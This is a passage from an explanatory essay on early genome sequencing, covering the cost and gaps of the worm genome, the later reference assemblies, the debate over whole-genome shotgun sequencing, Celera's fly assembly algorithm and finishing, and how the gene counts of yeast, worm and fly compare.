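The American and British funders shared the cost of a pilot on 3 Mb, and its success brought full funding in 1993.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Cosmid clusters cover about 60% of the genome |
| 1987 | 17,500 cosmids in some 700 contigs |
| 1989 | Map nearly complete, with YACs across most gaps |
| 1990 | Start of the 3 Mb pilot |
| 1993 | Full funding for both groups |
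| August 1995 | 21 Mb finished |
| December 1998 | Publication of 97 Mb |

The groups finished 76 Mb in the last 40 months, or almost 2 Mb a month. In November 1995, Waterston and Sulston had predicted in *The genome of Caenorhabditis elegans* that the rest would be ready by 1998, and it was, except for the gaps. At 23 Mb a year, the two groups together worked almost four times as fast as the whole yeast project in its best year. Finishing the human genome by 2005 would still take about 14 times their annual output.

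Much of the increase came from running more machines for longer. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Genome Team Deciphers Genetic Instructions for a Complete Animal* (1998) describes a few dozen sequencing machines working around the clock on most days of the week. The first shift arrived at 5:30 in the morning to unload the night's run, and the last left around midnight with the machines still running. Sequencing the worm took 2 million reads of 500 letters each, about tenfold coverage of the genome, or twice the figure Berks gave for a single cosmid. Overlaps between clones explain part of the difference, and yeast reads probably explain some of the rest. The groups may also have raised the coverage after 1995.

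Berks put the direct cost at about 45 cents per finished letter in 1995, already below the American funders' target of 50 cents, and expected it to fall towards 20 cents within a year. This figure applied to regions with good cosmids, and direct costs usually leave out buildings and administration.

The total spending is a rougher measure but covers the whole genome. According to the Sanger Centre's *The first sequence of an animal genome is essentially complete*, the Medical Research Council spent some £16 million over 15 years, and the National Institutes of Health committed a similar amount. Together that is about £32 million, or $53 million at the 1998 exchange rate, which is 55 cents a letter including the map. This total may leave out some of the £46.5 million from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. According to yourgenome's *The pilot project for the Human Genome Project*,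 that money founded the Sanger Centre in 1992, so it paid for much more than the worm.

It is unclear from the total whether the groups ever reached 20 cents a base. The last 76 Mb would have cost $15 million at that price and $34 million at 45 cents, and either amount leaves a plausible sum for the map, the pilot and the early sequencing. Even so, 55 cents a base is less than a fifth of what yeast had cost. At that price the human genome would cost about $1.6 billion, roughly half its budget, if human DNA were no harder to map and finish than worm DNA.

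### What "essentially complete" meant

In December 1998 the Consortium called the genome "essentially complete". The 97 Mb sequence came from 2,527 cosmids, 257 YACs, 113 fosmids and 44 PCR products. Three gaps remained near the ends of chromosomes, and two more, which no YAC spanned, lay inside chromosomes. The groups had not finished the shotgun phase in four other segments, and another 139 segments, each probably shorter than 1 kb, were missing from every subclone. The Consortium wrote that closing all of these gaps would take a long time and bring little biological benefit.

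Some people thought the announcement was generous in calling the sequence essentially complete. Hopkin (1999) reported in *Are We There Yet?* that about 70 of the hard gaps were still open seven months later. Francis Collins, who directed the National Human Genome Research Institute, admitted to her that the point at which one calls a sequence essentially complete is "a little arbitrary".

The Consortium estimated that its sequence covered more than 99 percent of the genome. It checked how much independently collected DNA matched the sequence, using reads from random clones of the whole genome and expressed sequence tags (ESTs), which are short reads from the messages of active genes. These tests are good at detecting missing genes but poor at detecting shortened repeats, because a read from any of 100 copies in the worm will still find a match if the assembly contains only 20.

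In 2005, Hillier and colleagues announced a sequence that ran unbroken from end to end of every chromosome. It had 100,291,840 letters, including the genome of the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing parts. The two internal gaps had remained until the end. The groups had about thirtyfold coverage in various kinds of clones and had searched a new BAC library, but no clone crossed either gap.

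The worm team eventually sequenced gaps without using large clones. They cut DNA taken directly from worms with one enzyme, isolated the fragment containing the gap on a gel, cut it again with a second enzyme, and purified it on another gel. They then broke it up and sequenced the pieces. Between 50 and 95 percent of this DNA came from elsewhere in the genome, but the team could recognise it because they had already sequenced the rest of the worm genome.

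Both gaps were much smaller than earlier gel measurements had suggested. The gap on chromosome III was 6 kb rather than 250 kb, and the one on chromosome IV was 20 kb rather than 70 kb. Hillier and colleagues suspected that the fragments had moved through the gel at an unusual speed, either because the DNA was too concentrated or because the sequence was odd. An odd sequence might also explain why the regions were so rare in the libraries. The same kind of measurement was much closer for a missing chromosome end, predicting 90 kb where the groups found 82 kb. A single estimate of a gap's size was therefore weak evidence of how much DNA was missing.

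### What long reads added

The 2005 sequence had no gaps, but it was missing some letters. The groups had not fully sequenced some long tandem repeats, in which copies lie end to end, and they included only sample copies of the largest. One of these is a block of genes for ribosomal RNA, which cells use to make protein. It is the worm's counterpart to the block on chromosome XII that the yeast project left out. Hillier and colleagues disclosed this, but many biologists assumed the reference was complete.

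Newer machines, which can read thousands of letters at a time, exposed further problems. Subirana and Messeguer compared the original sequence with two long-read assemblies in *How Long Are Long Tandem Repeats?* (2018). The repeats were generally in the same places but tended to be longer in the new assemblies. The two new assemblies also differed from each other, so longer reads did not immediately settle the true lengths. In 2019, another assembly, from a descendant of the standard laboratory strain, contained 1.8 Mb that the reference lacked, but its makers could not fully assemble ten regions.

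The current successor is CGC1, which Morishita and colleagues (2025) describe in *CGC1, a new reference genome for Caenorhabditis elegans*. It is 106.4 Mb long, about 6 Mb longer than the 2005 sequence. They combined accurate reads of 15 to 20 kb with less accurate reads that often exceeded 150 kb. A program joined the accurate reads into long contigs. The longer reads spanned all 54 gaps between the contigs, but people still had to assemble 43 of those gaps by hand.

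The ribosomal block was the hardest part. The copies of its unit, about 7,200 letters long, are so similar that Morishita and colleagues first had to find six positions where some copies differ by one letter and one place where some have four extra letters. They used these differences to line up the long reads, much as Sulston and Coulson had used fragments to line up cosmids. The finished block is 772 kb long and has 107 copies, while Hillier and colleagues had estimated about 55. Part of the difference may be real, since the number of copies can change between generations of worms.

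CGC1 also solved a problem with the source worms. The original clones came from different stocks of the standard strain, which had become genetically different over decades in separate laboratories. *WormBase in 2022*, a report on the worm biologists' shared database, notes that no single stock matches the old reference exactly. The yeast project had the same problem with chromosome III. For CGC1, biologists bred a line from one self-fertilising worm and froze many samples of it, so any laboratory can order animals that match the sequence very closely.

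The 97 Mb sequence of 1998 covers about 91 percent of the genome as measured by CGC1, well short of the 99 percent the Consortium claimed, but the missing DNA contained few genes. Of the 19,972 protein-coding genes in the old reference, 99.1 percent still encode at least one unchanged product in CGC1. Morishita and colleagues list 183 possible new genes, but 106 are copies of a single candidate inside the ribosomal block, and only 13 of the 183 have direct evidence of a protein. The Consortium's forecast of little biological return has held up well for genes. It is harder to judge for repeats, because biologists could hardly study their function while most of the copies were missing from the reference.

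## What did the fly project test?

The yeast and worm groups sequenced clones that they had already mapped, so their results could not show whether a laboratory could sequence a genome without a map. In 1999 a company, Celera Genomics, and several publicly funded groups used the fly genome to test this. Their method came from a proposal for the human genome that had met strong opposition.

### The proposal to shotgun the human genome

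In May 1997, the geneticist James Weber and the computer scientist Gene Myers published *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* in the journal *Genome Research*. They suggested breaking up DNA from at least a few people and reading 30 billion letters at random, which would give tenfold coverage of the human genome without a map of clones.

Weber and Myers planned to deal with repeats by reading each piece of DNA from both ends. The two reads from a 10 kb piece must lie about 10 kb apart in the genome and point towards each other. In the earlier example of a genome that runs A-R-B-R-C, a 10 kb piece can span the 2,000-letter repeat R, with one end in A and the other in B. A few such pairs show that B follows A, even though no single read crosses the repeat. They wanted at least half of the pieces to be 5 to 20 kb long. The rest would be short enough for the two reads to overlap in the middle,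 effectively making one longer read.

They also planned to use markers, short unique sequences that other groups had already located on the chromosomes. With a marker every 100 kb, a computer would only have to build a path from each marker to the next.

Weber and Myers supported the plan with a simulation. They assumed 400-letter reads and a genome in which repeats made up a quarter of the DNA, and they did not join two reads whose overlap lay inside a repeat. The average contig was 18 kb long at sixfold coverage and 226 kb at tenfold. In all 100 runs, a single scaffold spanned an imaginary chromosome of 400 Mb. About 16,000 gaps, averaging 70 letters each, would remain in the human genome. Lander and Waterman's formula gives about 8,000 gaps for such reads if joining two requires a 35-letter overlap, so repeats probably caused many of the others.

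They also expected shotgun sequencing to be cheaper. They estimated that clone-by-clone sequencing would cost 30 cents per finished letter, or $900 million for the genome. The shotgun reads would cost $300 million, at 1 cent per raw letter, and they allowed another $90 million for software and computing. Closing the gaps would cost extra, but they were willing to leave that for later. They called 99.99 percent accuracy an "arbitrary, mythical goal" and thought most biologists would rather have an imperfect sequence early.

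### Green's objections

Phil Green, who wrote PHRAP, replied in the same issue with *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* (Green, 1997). He complained that Weber and Myers had simulated where reads would fall and then assumed that a program would correctly join any two that overlapped outside a repeat. They had not assembled anything. Software that could handle a real genome of that size didn't exist.

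Green also thought the simulated repeats were too easy to assemble. The simulation scattered short repeats evenly, while real ones often cluster. Human DNA also contains duplicated regions of tens or hundreds of kilobases, which a 10 kb piece cannot span, and some have copies that are more than 99.9 percent identical. A whole-genome shotgun puts all the copies into the same assembly instead of separate clones, and Green estimated that the difficulty grows roughly with the square of the number of repeats.

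Using DNA from several people would make repeats even harder to identify, because human genomes differ at about one letter in 1,000. When two similar reads from one clone disagree, and the difference isn't a sequencing error, they must come from two copies of a repeat. In a mixture of people's DNA, they could also come from the same place in two different genomes.

Green expected finishing to be the worst part. A finisher on the worm project could retrieve a piece of DNA from the freezer, but a human shotgun would produce about 50 million pieces, too many to keep track of. Finishers would have to use PCR to copy the DNA for each gap from whole human DNA, which fails more often and copies every instance of a repeat. Green estimated that this would take at least 450,000 reactions. Because finishing came last, a fault such as mislabelled samples might stay hidden for years, until the only choice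 was to scrap the project.

Green said that mapping and preparing clones took less than 10 percent of a clone-by-clone budget, while the reads took 60 to 70 percent. Raising coverage from the usual sevenfold to tenfold would make the reads alone cost about as much as that whole budget, before any gaps were closed. The underlying disagreement was over the price of a read. If clone-by-clone sequencing costs 30 cents a letter and 70 percent of that buys sevenfold coverage, each raw letter costs 3 cents, three times what Weber and Myers had assumed.

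Weber and Myers had a stronger argument about time. They denied that collecting mapped clones was trivial and pointed out that nobody had yet covered a large part of a human chromosome without many gaps. Experience with the small genomes supports them. Goffeau and colleagues had warned that plans usually underestimate the cost of clone libraries, and the worm map took most of a decade.

Weber and Myers argued that whole-genome shotgun worked, citing the bacterial genomes of up to 1.8 Mb that Craig Venter's group had sequenced with it. Green replied that bacteria have very few repeats. He doubted that any pilot could be convincing, because one region of the human genome may not resemble the rest, and because most of the problems get worse with size.

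### How the fly experiment worked

In 1998 Venter and his colleagues announced that they would shotgun the human genome anyway, with the fly as a pilot. They did this at Celera, where Myers led work on the assembly software. Their partners were the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project (BDGP), led by Gerald Rubin, and its European counterpart. In *The Genome Sequence of Drosophila melanogaster* (2000), Adams, Celniker and colleagues named two goals: to test the strategy before using it on the human genome, and to give fly biologists a good sequence.

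The public groups had been sequencing the fly clone by clone and had finished about 29 Mb. This made the fly a much better test than an unexplored genome, because Celera's results could be checked for errors against the public groups' data. Drysdale and Bayraktaroglu (2000) called the collaboration "unprecedented" in *The Drosophila Genome*, a report from that year's fly conference.

The fly project targeted only part of the genome, the euchromatin. Adams and colleagues put the whole genome at about 180 Mb, a little more than the 165 Mb implied by Dolinski and Botstein's percentage. About 60 Mb of it is heterochromatin, which does not survive reliably in clones. Heterochromatin is mostly short sequences repeated for millions of letters around the centromeres, the points where a dividing cell pulls its chromosomes apart. The other 120 Mb is euchromatin, which the groups defined as the part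 that grows stably in BACs. It contains nearly all the known genes.

Celera started in May 1999 and produced 3.156 million reads with an average length of 551 letters. Myers, Sutton and colleagues (2000), in *A Whole-Genome Assembly of Drosophila*, calculated 14.6-fold coverage of the euchromatin, although Adams and colleagues gave 12.8-fold. Almost three-quarters of the reads belonged to pairs.

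| Length of piece | Pairs of reads | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kb | 654,000 | Linking neighbouring contigs |
| 10 kb | 497,000 | Crossing mobile elements, which are up to 9 kb long |
| 130 kb (BACs) | 12,152 | Linking distant parts of a chromosome |

The method depended on the pairs being right. In the first bacterial project, 10 to 20 percent were wrong, because samples could drift into a neighbouring lane of the gel and be mislabelled. Celera's new machines ran each sample through its own thin tube. Myers and colleagues checked the pairs against the public groups' finished clones and found that only 0.34 percent were wrong. Green thought this fault might go unnoticed for years, but it was easy to measure, at least where part of the genome had already been finished.

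Celera assembled the genome twice. The shotgun-only assembly used Celera's own reads and the BAC-end sequences that the French centre Genoscope had produced for the public projects. The joint assembly added 337,000 reads from lightly sequenced, mapped clones, and the finished public sequence cut into artificial reads. The software did not use the clones' known positions. In the large scaffolds, the public reads closed about a quarter of the gaps but added only 163 kb of sequence, or 0.14 percent, so the assembly hardly depended on public clone sequence. The public maps contributed more, because the team needed them to place the scaffolds on the chromosomes.

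### From reads to unique stretches

Myers and colleagues designed the assembler to make the safest decisions first and the doubtful ones later. It first trimmed each read to the part that was at least 98 percent accurate. It also masked sequences known to cause problems, such as ribosomal genes and heterochromatic repeats, so that no overlap could depend on them. This removed 7.5 percent of the sequence, and the assembler did not try to assemble those regions.

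The next program compared every read with every other, about 5 trillion pairs. One processor, comparing 32 million pairs a second, would need almost two days, so the team divided the work among several. The program recorded an overlap when two reads matched over at least 40 letters with less than 6 percent difference. A typical read end had about 14 overlaps. Some had as many as 4,000, a clear sign that those reads came from repeats.

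A third program joined reads only where their overlaps allowed a single arrangement. Myers called each joined piece a unitig. In the A-R-B-R-C genome, reads within A fit together in only one way, so they form a unitig. At the edge of R, the overlaps lead into both B and C, so the program stops there. The program reduced more than 3 million reads to 54,000 unitigs, almost all of them correct.

The dangerous exceptions are reads from deep inside R. Reads from both copies match each other perfectly, so they form a single unitig that merges two places in the genome. But that unitig contains about twice as many reads as expected, and Myers and colleagues used this excess to test for such merges.

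Let r be the number of reads that a unitig of a given length should contain if it is unique. Here a read starts every 38 letters on average. Let k be the number it does contain. If reads fall at random, the probability of finding k reads in a unique stretch is

r^k × e^(−r) / k!

If two copies have merged, the expected number is 2r, and the probability is

(2r)^k × e^(−2r) / k!

Dividing the first expression by the second leaves e^r / 2^k. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the score

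A = r − k ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.693. A unitig just over 10 kb long should have 267 reads. If it has 270, A is 267 − 187, or +80, and the unitig is almost certainly unique. If it has 530, A is 267 − 367, or −100, and two copies have almost certainly merged. The score changes sign at 385 reads.

The assembler accepted a unitig as unique only if A was above 10, meaning a unique stretch was at least 22,000 times as likely as a merged pair to produce that many reads. Short unitigs can't reach this score. A unitig with exactly the expected number of reads scores about 0.31 per read, so it needs at least 33 reads, or a length of about 1.2 kb, to pass. The assembler set shorter ones aside, even though many were correct.

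The test also assumes that reads are spread evenly across the genome. If a repeat grows poorly in bacteria and yields half the usual number of reads, two merged copies will look like one unique stretch. No incorrect unitig scored above 10 in simulations by Myers and colleagues, but these are a fair check only if their sampling was as uneven as in real libraries. On the real fly data, 9,413 unitigs passed, totalling 115.4 Mb, which is close to the expected size of the euchromatin.

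### Joining the pieces and filling the gaps

The assembler then used the pairs to order the unique unitigs. If the two reads of a pair lie in different unitigs, the pair shows which way each unitig faces and, because the length of the piece is known, roughly how far apart they are. A single pair could be false, so the program required at least two that agreed. Two false pairs would agree only if they matched by chance in position, direction and distance, which is extremely unlikely. On average, more than ten pairs supported each link. The 2 kb and 10 kb pairs built the first scaffolds, and the BAC pairs then joined these into larger ones.

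Most of the remaining gaps contained repeats. The assembler filled them in three rounds, using pieces the team called rocks, stones and pebbles. A rock was a unitig with a positive score and at least two pairs that tied it to its place. A stone had only one such pair, but it also had to belong to a chain of overlapping unitigs that crossed the whole gap. For pebbles, the program used no pairs and searched for the most convincing chain of overlaps.

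| Round | Pieces placed | Gaps closed |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 2,827 | 667 |
| Stones | 160 | 77 |
| Pebbles | 30,998 | 1,257 |

The pebbles round closed more gaps than the other two rounds combined, but it relied on the weakest evidence. Inside a long mobile element, the program could easily switch from one copy of the element to another because their overlaps looked equally good. Myers and colleagues knew that these switches had put some reads in the wrong place.

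Finally, the assembler lined up all the reads at each position and chose the most probable letter. The whole process took less than a week, and contigs in the finished assembly averaged 50 kb.

### How good was the assembly?

The 25 largest scaffolds of the joint assembly held more than 95 percent of its sequence, and the longest was 24 Mb long. Myers and colleagues checked the shotgun-only assembly against three kinds of public data.

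They first compared the order of the scaffolds with the public map of markers. Of 2,117 neighbouring pairs of markers, 17 were in a different order. Sequence from mapped clones supported the assembly in nine of these cases, and eight remained unresolved. They then compared the assembly with the public map of clones and found 11 disagreements. They traced all 11 to errors in the map, which contained one chimeric clone and ten misplaced clones. They were judging their own assembly, but they checked each conflict against other clones and the marker map.

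To check single letters, they compared Celera's sequence with the public one in a 2.9 Mb region around the gene *Adh*, the longest continuous stretch that the public groups had finished. Outside repeats, the two sequences differed at 140 letters, or 5 per 100 kb. Celera's sequence was therefore more than 99.99 percent accurate before any finishing, with half the error rate allowed for the human genome. At 78 of the 140 places, several of Celera's reads agreed with each other, so some of the errors may have been in the public sequence.

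The match was much worse in repeats, with about 380 differences per 100 kb. The region also had 15 larger differences, from 33 letters to 9 kb long. Some were real differences between flies, but eight lay inside mobile elements that the program had apparently filled with the wrong pebbles.

The fly genome assembly had far more gaps than Lander and Waterman's idealized model predicts. For 120 Mb at 14.6-fold coverage, with a 40-letter overlap, their formula predicts about four gaps, but the large scaffolds of the shotgun-only assembly had 1,887. Myers and colleagues also assembled a sample of the reads at 6.5-fold coverage and got 7,111 gaps, where the formula predicts about 3,400. The extra reads helped, but much less than they would have if the sampling had been random.

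Repeats explain only some of the gaps. In the joint assembly, 927 of the 1,434 gaps in large scaffolds had no read extending into them from either side, which suggests that the DNA there was hard to clone or read. Low coverage of the X chromosome was another cause. Celera took its DNA from embryos of both sexes, and males have only one X, so the X had about three-quarters of the usual coverage. Nearly half of the gaps that finishers later counted were on the X, which makes up less than a fifth of the euchromatin.

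Scaffolds assembled from the sample at 6.5-fold coverage still contained more than 95 percent of the sequence found in the larger data sets. A team willing to accept thousands of gaps could therefore get an early outline of a genome with far fewer reads than Weber and Myers had proposed.

### What finishing revealed

Green had predicted that finishing would be the hard part, but Myers and colleagues were more hopeful. They counted about two gaps per 99 kb in the joint assembly, compared with 3.8 in a project sequencing a plant from BACs, and concluded that finishing might take a similar effort. The comparison favoured the fly, which had 14.6-fold coverage against 8.6-fold for the plant. At 6.5-fold coverage, the fly had about six gaps per 99 kb.

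They were also too optimistic about speed. In March 2000, with 1,299 gaps left, they wrote that fewer than 100 might remain by the end of July. The second release, in October, still had about 1,300, according to BDGP's *Release 4 Notes* (2006). *Finishing a whole-genome shotgun*, by Celniker, Wheeler and colleagues (2002), announced the third release in December 2002, with 44 gaps left. Sequencing and assembling the genome had taken less than a year, and finishing it took almost three more.

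The finishers, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Baylor College of Medicine, went back to clones. According to BDGP's *Release 2.5 Drosophila Genomic Sequence* (2002), Celera gave them its raw data, sorted by position in the genome. They divided the reads among about 950 overlapping BACs, added a few reads from each BAC, and reassembled each BAC separately with Green's PHRAP. As on the worm project, they cut the BACs with enzymes and compared the fragments with the new sequence.

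This finishing work took 15,344 directed reads. Green's estimate of 450,000 reactions for the human genome works out to about 17,500 for a genome the size of the fly's euchromatin, so he was nearly right about the amount of work, though wrong about how finishers would have to do it. They used PCR for only 290 fragments and sequenced more than 1,000 stored clones, because a project with little over a million pieces could keep track of them. It was still unknown whether a human project could keep track of 50 million.

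The finished sequence confirmed that the unique parts of the second release were good. Outside mobile elements, the release had one wrong letter in 22,000 on most chromosomes. On the thinly covered X chromosome it had one in 5,000, twice the rate allowed by the human genome standard. Celniker and colleagues also found seven large assembly errors, one of which had reversed a third of the tiny fourth chromosome. Biologists could work around the 1,107 gaps that the release had marked, but they had no way to know about another 424 places where more than 20 letters were missing or extra.

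The second release of the fly genome had the wrong sequence for most mobile elements. Only 380 of 1,572 full or partial elements were correct. All but 57 of these were shorter than 900 letters, so two reads could cover them. The 57 were correct because the Berkeley group had already finished them from clones. For longer elements, the assembler usually produced a mixture of several copies, with about one wrong letter in 124. Celniker and colleagues, who included Myers and Venter, concluded that the original way of assembling repeats "was flawed".

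Some of this came from the software rather than from shotgun sequencing. Celera ran improved versions of its assembler on almost the same reads, adding only 62,000 that it had earlier discarded by mistake. Celniker and colleagues compared the results with the finished euchromatin.

| Shotgun-only assembly | First, published 2000 | March 2001 | July 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of finished sequence recovered | 97.6% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
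| Gaps | 2,173 | 2,315 | 1,130 |
| Wrong letters per 100 kb | 40 | 22 | 11 |
| Misassembled mobile elements | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Scaffolds out of order | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The error rate fell by almost three-quarters with hardly any new data, and nearly met the human genome standard of 10 errors per 100 kb. This is a strong argument against Green's claim that a flawed shotgun would have to be scrapped, because Celera could keep the reads and rewrite the program. But it is hard to improve an assembler without knowing where it makes errors, and the fly team had an increasingly complete clone-based sequence to check its output against.

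Powledge reported in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* that whole-genome shotgun sequencing had become a conventional method by the end of 2002. She cited the finished fly sequence and a new draft of the mouse genome.

### Where the fly was too easy

The first fly assembly, published in March 2000, did not settle the argument about the human genome. Strivens (2000), in *Life Will Never Be the Same*, reported "significant debate" at a genome meeting that May about whether the method would work on larger genomes, and there were good reasons to doubt that it would.

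The fly's repeats were the kind that Weber and Myers's method handles best. Most were mobile elements shorter than 10 kb, so a 10 kb piece could span one and reach unique DNA on both sides. Myers and colleagues classed 9.5 percent of the assembly as repetitive, while Weber and Myers had assumed 25 percent for humans. Celniker and colleagues found that, apart from mobile elements and very simple sequences, perfect repeats of more than 100 letters made up less than 1 percent of the euchromatin, and noted that duplications are much more common in mammals. The fly therefore offered little evidence about the long, nearly identical duplications that had worried Green most. The collapse test might detect that two such copies had merged, but 10 kb pairs could not separate them, and there were only 12,152 BAC pairs.

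The fly project also did not test whether the assembler could handle a mixture of several people's DNA. Celera used an inbred strain whose flies were almost genetically identical, so when two reads of the same stretch disagreed, the cause was rarely a real genetic difference. Even this strain had one large variation, a stretch of more than 30 kb that appeared once in half of the BACs from that region and twice in the other half.

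The human genome is also 25 times as long as the fly's euchromatin. At equal coverage, a program that compares every read with every other would have 625 times as many pairs to check, so two days of work for one processor would become about three years. More processors can solve that problem, but they would not reduce confusion among repeats, which Green predicted would also grow with the square of the number of repeats. The fly project could not test his prediction because the fly genome has few duplications.

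The groups had also excluded heterochromatin from the start, so the accuracy figure of "over 99.99 percent" applies to the easier two-thirds of the genome. The shotgun did pick up scattered unique stretches within heterochromatin that would not have grown in BACs. These totaled about 16.5 Mb in the July 2002 assembly, in many small pieces that nobody could place on a chromosome. *Genetic variation in recalcitrant repetitive regions of the Drosophila melanogaster genome* estimates that the main scaffolds of the 2000 release covered 66 percent of the genome of a female fly. The 2014 reference covered 76 percent, and a recent assembly of a descendant of the same strain covered 81 percent.

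## What did the small genomes reveal, and what did they leave unexplained?

The first thing biologists wanted from each of the three genomes was a list of its genes. The fly groups left out the heterochromatin, but this did little harm to the fly list because heterochromatin contains few known genes. The three lists contradicted several expectations, and nobody knew what many of the listed genes did.

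### Five thousand unfamiliar genes in yeast

When the yeast project began, geneticists had defined perhaps 1,000 yeast genes. Goffeau and colleagues counted 5,885 likely protein genes in the finished sequence. They started with the 6,275 open reading frames long enough to encode a protein of at least 100 amino acids, then rejected 390 as unlikely to produce a protein. Three letters encode one amino acid, and 3 of the 64 possible triplets are stop signals, so a run of 100 random triplets has a chance of (61/64)^100, or about 0.8 percent, of containing no stop. A long open reading frame is usually a gene, but a genome of 12 million letters will contain some that arose by chance. The 100-amino-acid cut-off also excluded any real gene for a shorter protein.

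A simple method of finding genes works in yeast because only about 4 percent of its genes contain an intron. Yeast also has a gene every 2 kb, and open reading frames fill almost 70 percent of the sequence. Goffeau and colleagues expected to have to search 30 kb or more of the human genome to find each gene.

The yeast sequence revealed genes that biologists had failed to find or believed absent. Biologists had claimed that yeast lacks histone H1, a protein that helps to pack DNA in other organisms, but its gene was on chromosome XVI. Several groups had searched hard for the yeast gene for gamma tubulin, part of the cell's internal skeleton, which turned up on chromosome XII. Before the whole sequence became available in 1996, a failed search could always mean that nobody had yet looked in the right place. With the sequence, biologists could begin to argue that a gene was really missing.

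A computer could classify about half of the yeast proteins by their similarity to proteins of known function. Often the match gave only a general description, such as "protein kinase", an enzyme that attaches phosphate to other proteins. It did not show which proteins the kinase acts on, or what goes wrong in a cell without it. Goffeau and colleagues concluded that biologists would still need experiments to find this out.

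### Copies that do different jobs

Yeast also has more apparent duplicate genes than expected for such a compact genome. Some lie in large blocks, where the same genes occur in the same order on two chromosomes. The longest pair of blocks covers 120 kb of chromosome IV and 170 kb of chromosome II. Goffeau and colleagues interpret these blocks as the remains of ancient duplications. If so, the blocks in the longest pair have changed a great deal since. The shorter one should hold about 60 protein genes, at one gene every 2 kb, but only 13 have a recognisable partner in the other block.

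The duplicates raised the question of why a cell would keep two genes for one job. One answer is that the two proteins can work in different parts of the cell. Yeast has three genes for citrate synthase, a metabolic enzyme. Two lie in a duplicated block on chromosomes III and XIV, and the third is on chromosome XVI. The protein from the chromosome XIV gene works in the mitochondria, while the one from the chromosome III gene works in small compartments called peroxisomes. Biologists could tell these two genes apart because they already understood how yeast cells direct proteins to particular compartments, whereas sequence similarity alone would have suggested that one gene was a spare.

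Goffeau and colleagues suspected that much of the other redundancy was also "more apparent than real". They proposed that many duplicates help yeast survive conditions it never meets in a laboratory but often meets in nature, such as on a rotting fig or grape. This is reasonable, but the citrate synthase genes support it only weakly, because they differ in where their proteins work inside the cell, not in the conditions that require them. The idea was also hard to test because biologists knew so little about wild yeast. They had only recently established that it lives on wine grapes.

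### The worm forecast that failed

The worm groups tried to predict their gene count long before they had finished. By August 1995 they had 21.14 Mb of sequence, in which their gene-finding program had identified about 3,980 genes. If the rest of the 100 Mb genome were similar, the total would be

3,980 × 100 / 21.14 ≈ 18,800

They had a reason to distrust this figure, since they had deliberately started with regions that they believed to be rich in genes. Berks therefore reported an estimate based on ESTs. These short reads can come from any active gene, whether or not anyone has sequenced that part of the genome. Suppose that a share s of all the worm's ESTs match genes in the finished region. If that region also holds a share s of all the genes, the total number of genes is

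N = 3,980 / s

Berks estimated that the worm had 13,000 genes, plus or minus 500, which implies that the groups had found about 31 percent of them in about a fifth of its DNA.

In 1998 the Consortium reported 19,099 worm genes in *Genome Sequence of the Nematode C. elegans*. The forecast was about 6,100 genes too low, an error 12 times its stated margin. An estimate by simple proportion would have been off by about 300.

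| Estimate | Genes in the whole genome | Average spacing outside the first 21 Mb |
|---|---|---|
| EST method, 1995 | 13,000 | One gene per 8.7 kb |
| Simple proportion, 1995 | 18,800 | One gene per 5.3 kb |
| Count in 1998 | 19,099 | One gene per 5.0 kb |

Unless the groups later found many more genes in the first 21 Mb, that region was not rich in genes. The groups had thought it was rich partly because geneticists had located many genes there through mutants, and partly because many cDNAs, the DNA copies of gene messages from which ESTs come, mapped there. Both kinds of evidence over-represent genes that are very active or that cause obvious harm when they fail, so the EST correction repeated the bias it was supposed to remove.

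Berks had stated the crucial assumption that gene activity in the sequenced region was typical of the whole genome. The margin of 500 is very unlikely to have accounted for the possibility that this assumption was wrong.

One explanation is that ESTs come disproportionately from conserved genes, those with recognisable relatives in distant species. Conserved genes made up about 42 percent of the worm's total. The Consortium found a matching EST for 60 percent of them, but for only 20 percent of the other genes. If the first 21 Mb had an unusually large share of conserved genes, it would also have had an unusually large share of the ESTs.

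The 1998 rates can be used to check whether this bias is large enough. The table shows what the EST method would have predicted at those rates for different shares of conserved genes in the first region.

| Conserved share of genes in the first 21 Mb | Forecast by the EST method |
|---|---|
| 45% | 18,500 |
| 60% | 16,000 |
| 85% | 13,000 |

Berks reported that about 45 percent of the genes in the region matched an entry in the public databases. If that share is right, the bias explains almost none of the error, because the forecast would have been about 17,800 even if every EST had come from a conserved gene. The true share was probably higher, because the 1995 databases were much smaller and did not include the complete yeast genome. But a share of 85 percent, twice the average for the whole worm, is hard to believe.

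Differences in gene activity probably account for much of the rest. In the 1998 rates, a gene counts as matched whether it has one EST or a hundred. The 1995 calculation seems to have counted individual ESTs, so a few very active genes could have strongly affected the result. Adams and colleagues later found that nearly half of all fly ESTs match only 5 percent of the fly's genes. The worm's ESTs may have been less concentrated in a few genes, since the laboratory that produced most of them used methods to reduce the most common messages.

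The layout of the worm's chromosomes also fits this explanation. According to Hillier and colleagues, essential genes are more common near the centres of most chromosomes, while large families of related genes are more common on the arms. Some of these families encode receptors for smells and other chemical signals. If a worm makes a receptor in only a few nerve cells, a sample taken from whole animals will contain little of its RNA, so ESTs will tend to miss the gene.

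The Consortium said its analyses did not support another possible explanation, that the forecast was nearly right and false predictions had inflated the later count. False predictions would also explain why so few of the unconserved genes had ESTs. Better evidence against false predictions as the explanation came in 2005, when Hillier and colleagues listed 19,735 genes and reported direct experimental support for more than 90 percent of them. That makes at least 17,700 genes, far more than 13,000, although the only support for some was a very short tag from an RNA message.

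### Why the fly has fewer genes than the worm

Adams and colleagues counted 13,601 genes in the fly, about 5,500 fewer than in the worm. This was surprising because the fly has more DNA and a more elaborate body, with wings, legs and compound eyes. The exact difference was uncertain, but no plausible correction would have given the fly more genes than the worm. Two gene-finding programs gave counts for the fly that differed by about 4,000, and by late 1999 the worm's count had dropped to about 18,400.

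Most of the difference in gene number comes from duplicated genes. When the fly genome was published, biologists compared all the predicted proteins within each species and grouped similar ones into families. Their gene counts differed slightly from those in the original announcements.

| | Yeast | Worm | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted genes | 6,241 | 18,424 | 13,601 |
| Distinct families | 4,383 | 9,453 | 8,065 |
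| Additional members of those families | 1,858 | 8,971 | 5,536 |

The worm has 4,823 more genes than the fly in this comparison. About 3,400 of these are additional members of gene families, and only about 1,400 represent extra families. One large group of receptors, which includes the worm's chemical sensors, has about 1,100 members in the worm and 160 in the fly, which accounts for about a fifth of the difference. The fly also has its own expanded families. For example, it has 199 enzymes related to the digestive enzyme trypsin, while the worm has seven.

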